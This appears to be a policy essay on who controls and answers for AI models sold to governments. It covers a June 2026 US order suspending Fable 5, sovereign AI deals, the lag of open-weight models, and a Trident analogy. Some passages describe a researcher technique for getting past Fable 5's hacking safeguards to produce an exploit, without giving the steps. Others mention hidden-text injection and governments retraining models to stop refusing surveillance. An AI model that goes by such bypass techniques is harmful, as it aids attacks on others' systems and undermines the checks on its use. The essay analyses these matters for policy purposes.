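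The more common objection is that only the developer knows the model's weaknesses, so a government that controls it can't use that control well. This is largely true on the day of delivery, because the government did not choose the training data or see the failed tests. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act with two widely used standards for managing AI risk. It finds that most of the evidence these rules produce comes from the stages near deployment, whereas developers make the most consequential decisions earlier, at the stages regulators see least.

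After a handover, the developer remains responsible for the decisions it made while training the model, and it still controls what it tells the recipient. Drupal, the website software, has worked this way for years. Its security team cannot install a fix on anyone's website, but it prepares the fix, publishes a warning and tells owners to upgrade. Owners who ignore the warning are responsible for what follows.

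The principle fails if "control" means only possession of the current copy, because a developer could then escape responsibility for a flaw it knew about by delivering the model quickly. The warning requirement in *Boyle* prevents this by making the supplier's protection depend on what it disclosed.

### Dividing the duties

The table divides the main duties according to who made each decision and who knew about the danger. No current law divides them all this way, so a contract would have to.

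| Duty | Developer's part | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Describe training choices, trained limits and known flaws | Record what officials knew when they accepted the model |
| Modification | State which kinds of fine-tuning it has tested | Answer for its own changes and keep the earlier version |
| Safeguards | Answer for those its own staff run | Answer for the rest |
| Incidents | Report what it learns and check its other copies | Tell the developer promptly, in secret if necessary |
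| Decisions to use the model | Correct claims about its abilities that it knows to be false | Name the official who authorised each use |
| Compensation | Pay for harm from flaws it concealed and from its own negligence | Pay for harm from features it chose and changes it made |

Some accidents will have more than one cause. In the illustrative repair timetable, the developer needs two weeks to make and test a repair, and the agency takes another ten to install it. If the developer warns the agency on the first day and the flaw causes an accident in week eight, the agency should bear most of the cost, because it had the repair and could have restricted the model while it waited. If the accident instead happens on the second day, liability should depend on whether the agency had time to act on the warning and whether the developer should have found the flaw before delivery.

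The government's share of compensation would be the hardest to obtain. Congress would have to let people claim against the government where it is now immune, or set up a fund for them. Without that, *Boyle* would protect a developer that warned the Army and followed its orders, the Army would be immune, and the injured person could be left with nothing. Brennan made the same complaint about Boyle's family in 1988. If Congress responds to *Hencely* by giving contractors more protection, it should at the same time give the people they injure another way to get compensation.

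## Dependence and autonomy in sovereign AI deals

A contract between a developer and a government can specify who repairs a model and who pays when it causes harm. But the contract does not bind the developer's own government, which can forbid the developer from fulfilling it. In June 2026 the United States gave Anthropic such an order, and customers worldwide lost access to two models in one evening.

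### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, so Anthropic limited it to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it for defensive security work.

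The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, while its older models kept working.

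The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 pointed out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

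Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking to officials about restoring access to Mythos 5 for more of its partners, including the foreign ones.

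Those partners had a good reason to want it. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had used Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Some of them provided health care, power or water. The organisations lost this defensive tool because somebody had found a flaw in a different product's safeguards.

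This cut-off was relatively mild. It lasted eighteen days, was not aimed at any foreign government, and left customers able to use older versions of Claude. Even so, HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, which says that its business suffered when its Canadian teams lost access. A state with its own readable copy of Fable 5 could have used it throughout the cut-off.

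### Access by permission

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Some delegates and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The National (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that American and European companies had a "mutual interest" in sharing technology.

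The French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous such models could be, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access. To guard against such a cutoff, he promised more money for French AI.

The summit did not produce a right of access. The leaders pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI while talks on the scheme continued (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes commitments on shared data, impartial evaluations of models and common standards for assessing them. Bitter expects the other members to pursue both cooperation with the United States and independence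 from it.

The US government has started to control which partners get early access to companies' most capable hacking models, a choice the companies used to make themselves. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but two people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, in The Information, reported that by September companies were competing to join an American "trusted partner" programme that few outsiders understood.

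A foreign ministry on such a list would be better off than it was on 12 June. But the government that grants a place on the list can take it away as quickly as it stopped Fable 5. A treaty that required several months' notice before access was withdrawn would be worth much more to an ally. Anthropic wants a transparent statutory process for deciding when the government may block a model, but even that would probably give foreign customers few rights.

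After June, Anthropic also became more closely tied to the American government. It promised the government early access to its most capable new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. These promises are sensible for safety, but a foreign buyer should note that Anthropic has made them only to the American government.

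### What four sovereign AI deals reveal

Companies sell very different arrangements as sovereign AI, which usually means AI that a state can run under its own jurisdiction or control. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help building data centres and a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries invest in Stargate, the company's American data-centre project. The first deal was with the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and says the company developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government.

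The data centre is in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI keeps close control of the models. In its security policy for the programme, OpenAI states that no person or organisation gets access to its models without its direct approval. It also reviews the risks before deploying each new model, because some may be too dangerous to deploy in certain places. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can build frontier models themselves and that most want to adapt the best ones available. Both claims are probably true, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in making them because it sells adapted models.

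Google gives up more of its connection to the system. Customers keep its air-gapped cloud in their own data centres. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that three Singaporean agencies will run Google's Gemini models this way. One of them, a technology agency in the defence ministry, began piloting an earlier version in 2023, according to CSIT (2023). In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that a NATO agency had bought the air-gapped system for a training and analysis centre.

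Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, are due to have two air-gapped Google clouds by the end of 2027, according to Heise's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. BWI, a company owned by the federal government, signed the contract. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* says that local staff can manage and maintain the system and that Google has no access to it. The choice of models to run on the cloud is separate from this contract.

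In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French developer, covering the forces and related bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) quotes Mistral as saying that its products will run on France's own infrastructure and that it will fine-tune models on defence data. The agreement lasts three years and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. By October the forces' uses of Mistral included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work with a robotics unit, according to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

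The table compares these four deals with the case of a state that simply downloads a published model. "Unknown" means the parties have not made the term public.

| Deal | Holds readable weights | Runs the model | Modifies it | Updates it | Can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the UAE | Nobody without OpenAI's approval | Unknown | Unknown, though OpenAI offers a customised ChatGPT | OpenAI, after a risk review | Unknown |
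| Google and Singapore | Unknown | Unknown: the system is in the agencies' data centres, but Google sells it as "fully managed" | Unknown | Google supplies; the rest is unknown | Unknown |
| Google and the Bundeswehr | Unknown | BWI | Unknown | Google supplies the platform's updates; BWI reportedly installs them | Unknown |
| Mistral and the French forces | Unknown, though the models run on French infrastructure | The ministry and its agencies | Mistral; whether the ministry may do so is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
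| A state that downloads published weights | The state | The state | The state | The state, if a developer publishes a new version | The state |

The right-hand column matters most to a government worried by what happened in June, and it is unknown for every deal with a company. Google cannot remotely switch off a disconnected system. But software can stop by itself when a licence runs out, and Sambi (2026) explains that the air-gapped cloud runs on hardware that Google supplies, so a customer would eventually need Google for spare parts. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* supplement a separate agreement with each customer, and those agreements probably contain the missing information. The phrase "fully managed", from Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*, does not specify whose staff manage the system once it is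 disconnected. Xpert.Digital gives a clearer but less reliable account of the German deal, in which only BWI's staff operate the system and updates arrive on physical media.

Governments can reasonably keep some terms secret, since an enemy would benefit from knowing how long an army's AI would work after being cut off from its supplier. Parliaments should still see those terms. A minister who calls a deal sovereign should at least be able to tell a committee in private what would happen to the model if the supplier withdrew.

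### The case for autonomy

Supporters of sovereign AI usually rely on three premises:

1. A foreign supplier or its government can end a state's access to a model.
2. That government may use the threat to win concessions.
3. People who control the tools of public power should answer to the public.

Advocates of sovereign AI conclude that a state should hold and run its own models. Their concerns are largely right, but they do not all justify giving the state the same powers, and a state can often address one of them without being able to read the model's weights.

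Access can end suddenly, and a state must be able to keep working until it has a replacement. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, while Anthropic had 90 minutes in June. A state that keeps a second model ready needs less time. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting the state off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25%. But the risks from two American suppliers are not independent, because one order could stop both. The second model should come from a company under another government, or be an open-weight model that the state has already installed and tested.

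There is less evidence that a government would use AI to coerce its allies. The June order was about a security flaw, and nobody has shown that Washington wanted anything from foreign customers in exchange for lifting it. But the United States has used its supply of weapons for political ends, as when it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme. One restraint, suggested by Macron's warning, is that customers would leave American companies if such threats became common. Leaving would take years, though, so it would do little to help a government in the middle of a crisis.

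Readable weights protect a state from coercion better than an encrypted copy does, but not completely. The state would still want new versions of the model, and it would need chips, the best of which are American designs that the United States has restricted before. France has reduced its exposure by choosing Mistral, but only for the part of the system that Mistral makes.

Secrecy is another reason to run a model domestically. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Army Recognition raises a similar concern about American data laws in defending the choice of Mistral. A model on an air-gapped network avoids this problem whether or not its users can read the weights.

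A government that buys AI as a service will find the premise about public power the hardest to satisfy. If a model helps to decide who gets a disability benefit, its training affects the decisions, and voters cannot remove the people who trained it. Officials therefore need to be able to find out how the model treats claimants, correct it and refuse an update that makes it worse. A government can secure this by fine-tuning its own copy or by regulating the developer, which is much easier if the developer is based in the same country. The French parliament can pass a law that binds Mistral, whereas Germany has limited power over what Google does in California.

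France has extended the same policy to its civil service. On 16 June 2026 it rolled out a French model to state employees and barred them from using tools such as ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026). The rollout came four days after the American order, but the plan was older. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets out a trial of Mistral's proprietary models in government products, to run until June 2026. The order made the policy easier to defend but did not cause it. The state does not own the model, so its civil servants still depend on a company, though one subject to French law.

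### What a state takes on

The eighteen days also show what the supplier contributes. Anthropic learned of a flaw, trained a classifier to address it, had American testers examine the result and released it to every customer at once. A state with its own copy of the model would have had to get the classifier from Anthropic or build one. It might not have needed one, because the flaw let users get around limits on hacking, and a ministry can choose its users. But the next flaw might matter more on a closed network, for example if it made the model obey text hidden in files.

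A state that runs its own model also has to test it, and few have a testing body like Britain's AI Security Institute. Singapore is building some testing capacity with its supplier. GovInsider reports that three of its public bodies and Google were exploring a "sandbox", a closed environment for trying out AI agents before public bodies rely on them. This would give Singapore's staff useful experience, but Google would help design the tests for its own product.

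Allies could share much of the testing. If ten countries run the same published model, their files are identical, so a hidden flaw that one country finds is in all ten copies. The impartial evaluations and common standards that the G7 has promised could help, and would be more useful to a middle-sized country than another national testing body with a dozen staff. Each country would still have to test its own fine-tuned versions.

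Each additional copy of a closed frontier model also creates another place from which it can be stolen. This concern barely applies to published weights, which anyone can download. A government that wants autonomy without adding to the risk of theft therefore has a reason to start with published models, as long as they are good enough.

### How far behind are open weights?

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models on sale, and the leading American developers also have stronger unreleased models. The size of the gap varies with the task. American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, although the newer K3.1 Pro is much better. But Kimi K2.7, an earlier model, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report that led the US government to stop Fable 5.

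For a ministry, its own habits may matter as much as the gap. Suppose open models are six months behind, the ministry takes three months to approve a new model, and it installs a new one every year. On installation day its model is 9 months behind the frontier. Just before the next replacement it is 21 months behind, and the average is:

*6 + 3 + 12/2 = 15 months*

If the ministry installed a new model every three months instead, the average would be 6 + 3 + 3/2 = 10.5 months. That would help more than halving the gap between open and closed models, which would bring the average down to 12. A ministry that bought closed models for the same network and replaced them once a year would be 9 months behind on average. (All these durations are invented, apart from the rough size of the gap.)

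An older model is good enough for a great deal of government work, such as translation and summaries. Having an older model matters most when an opponent has a newer one. A country that defends its electricity grid with last year's model may face attackers who use this year's, so cyber defence is a poor area in which to accept a long delay in getting newer models for the sake of independence. It is also the area where the American government has been most willing to restrict access.

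Most of the best open models are Chinese, which many governments see as a problem. A ministry that has downloaded a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot cannot suddenly lose access to it, but is less protected from hidden behaviour in the weights. Mistral offers a European alternative and published its latest model for download in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026). Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Associated Press that the G7 should aim to make "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. He would benefit from such a policy, but a strong second supplier would help buyers even if they never used it, because the leading supplier would have less power over them.

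### A government that turns AI on its own citizens

Autonomy protects a government from outside interference, including interference that might have stopped it from doing wrong. Police states have always needed large numbers of people to read letters, listen to calls and keep files. Some of those people refuse, work slowly or talk to journalists. A model can do much of the reading, and a government that has readable weights can train it not to refuse. A foreign developer that hosts the model may be one of the few remaining parties outside the government's control that can see or stop the work.

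One reply is that private foreign companies are poor guardians. They do not answer to the people they would be protecting, and they have a financial reason not to look closely at what their customers do. Microsoft, for example, learned of the Israeli military's surveillance from a newspaper. Companies also choose customers with their own government's interests in mind. OpenAI says its programme for countries promotes "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The programme's first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI may well have obtained good safeguards there, but it has not published the terms that would show this.

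A company that can cut off a government's access to an AI model to stop it from persecuting its citizens can also stop it from doing its lawful work. The June order ended access for both hospitals and ministries, with no finding that any of them had done anything wrong. If foreign officials can also cut off access, they can protect the population or endanger it, and the population cannot control them or vote them out.

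These replies are convincing for a country with independent courts, a free press and a parliament that can demand documents. Such a country should rely on domestic checks, such as a court that controls access to the databases a model searches. The replies are much weaker for a country with none of these institutions. A distant company that relies on occasional press reports is a poor check on a dictatorship, but removing it makes things worse. Developers should therefore not give readable weights of a frontier model to a government whose own institutions could not stop it from misusing them. Refusing has a limited effect, because the government can still download a published model some months behind the frontier.

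Supplying AI models to security services calls for caution in democracies too. HTX, one of the three Singaporean agencies with Google's air-gapped system, develops technology for the police and other home-affairs services. Nothing suggests that HTX has misused Gemini, but Google would be unlikely to find out if it did, and the same would be true of any police force with such a system. Before the police start using one, the government buying it should name the independent body that will read the logs.

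### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain has lived with a similar choice for more than sixty years. In the early 1960s it planned to arm its nuclear bombers with Skybolt, an American missile still in development. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, mainly because of its cost and poor results, and Britain had no replacement. President John F. Kennedy then agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The two countries later extended the agreement to Polaris's successor, Trident.

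Four British submarines carry Trident missiles. Britain builds the submarines and makes the warheads, with some American parts. The submarines collect the missiles from a pool at Kings Bay, Georgia, that Britain shares with the US Navy, and the missiles go back there for major maintenance. Britain has paid for a share of the pool but does not own particular missiles.

Only the prime minister can authorise the firing of Britain's Trident missiles, and the British government says that the system needs no American code, satellite or permission. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government.

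Britain has three of the five powers, since it holds the missiles on its submarines, decides when to use them and can withdraw them at will. It depends on the United States for the other two, modifying and updating them. The United States could also withdraw its support, but the effect would be slow. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that without any American cooperation the force would probably last months rather than years.

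Britain accepts this dependence because a deterrent works if an enemy believes that a submarine already at sea can strike back today, and nobody in Washington can stop it from doing so. A few months would give Britain some time to negotiate or look for alternatives, though hardly enough to build a new missile. France wanted more independence, so it builds its own submarines, missiles and warheads, and it has made much the same choice with Mistral.

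An AI arrangement like Trident would give the state a readable copy of each version it has approved, while the supplier continued to make new versions and repairs. The state would be better off than Britain in one respect, because model weights do not need to go back to the supplier for maintenance, as Britain's missiles go back to Georgia. But a deterrent can work for decades without being fired, whereas a ministry would use its model all day and would notice every month that it fell further behind. Britain also has an unusually close military relationship with its supplier. Most governments that want frontier weights could not get similar terms, and an agreement that took decades to build does not show how a new customer would fare in its first dispute with a supplier.

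### Which powers for which purpose

A single national policy on "sovereign AI" will give some offices more independence than they need and others too little. Governments would do better to ask, for each use, how long the state could manage without the model and who would suffer if officials misused it. The table gives a reasonable starting point for a democracy that buys models from abroad.

| Purpose | Powers the state should have | What it can leave to the supplier |
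|---|---|---|
| Letters, translation and other office work | The right to leave, with a second supplier ready | Everything else |
| Decisions about benefits or taxes | To refuse an update, keep a tested version and correct unfair results | Storing the weights, if another copy is available |
| Hospitals and electricity grids | To run a simpler reserve model during a cut-off | The main model and its repairs |
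| Cyber defence | To run a reserve model and reach more than one frontier supplier | Most updates, since speed matters more than independence |
| Intelligence analysis | To run the model on its own closed network and decide who uses it | Making new versions |
| Military operations | To hold readable weights, run them without outside help and go back to an earlier version | Making new versions in peacetime |
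| Policing and domestic surveillance | To run the model, while a court or other independent body controls access to the data | Repairs, but not the decision about whom to investigate |

Most of these uses do not require a full handover. In several of them, the state could accept encrypted weights if the contract guaranteed that its last approved version would keep working until the state could replace it. For a large department, the Pentagon's 180 days is a sensible minimum. The decryption keys would already have to be in the country, because a promise to send them later would not help on an evening like that of 12 June.

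The developer's own government needs fewer of these protections against a cut-off, since it can order the company to keep supplying the model. But its conduct needs more checks, because it is the only customer that can also threaten the company's business. In the police and intelligence agencies of any country, including the United States, the unit that uses a model should not have the power to modify it. If a surveillance team wants its model to refuse fewer requests, an official outside the team should have to approve the change, and a record of it should go to the body that reads the logs.
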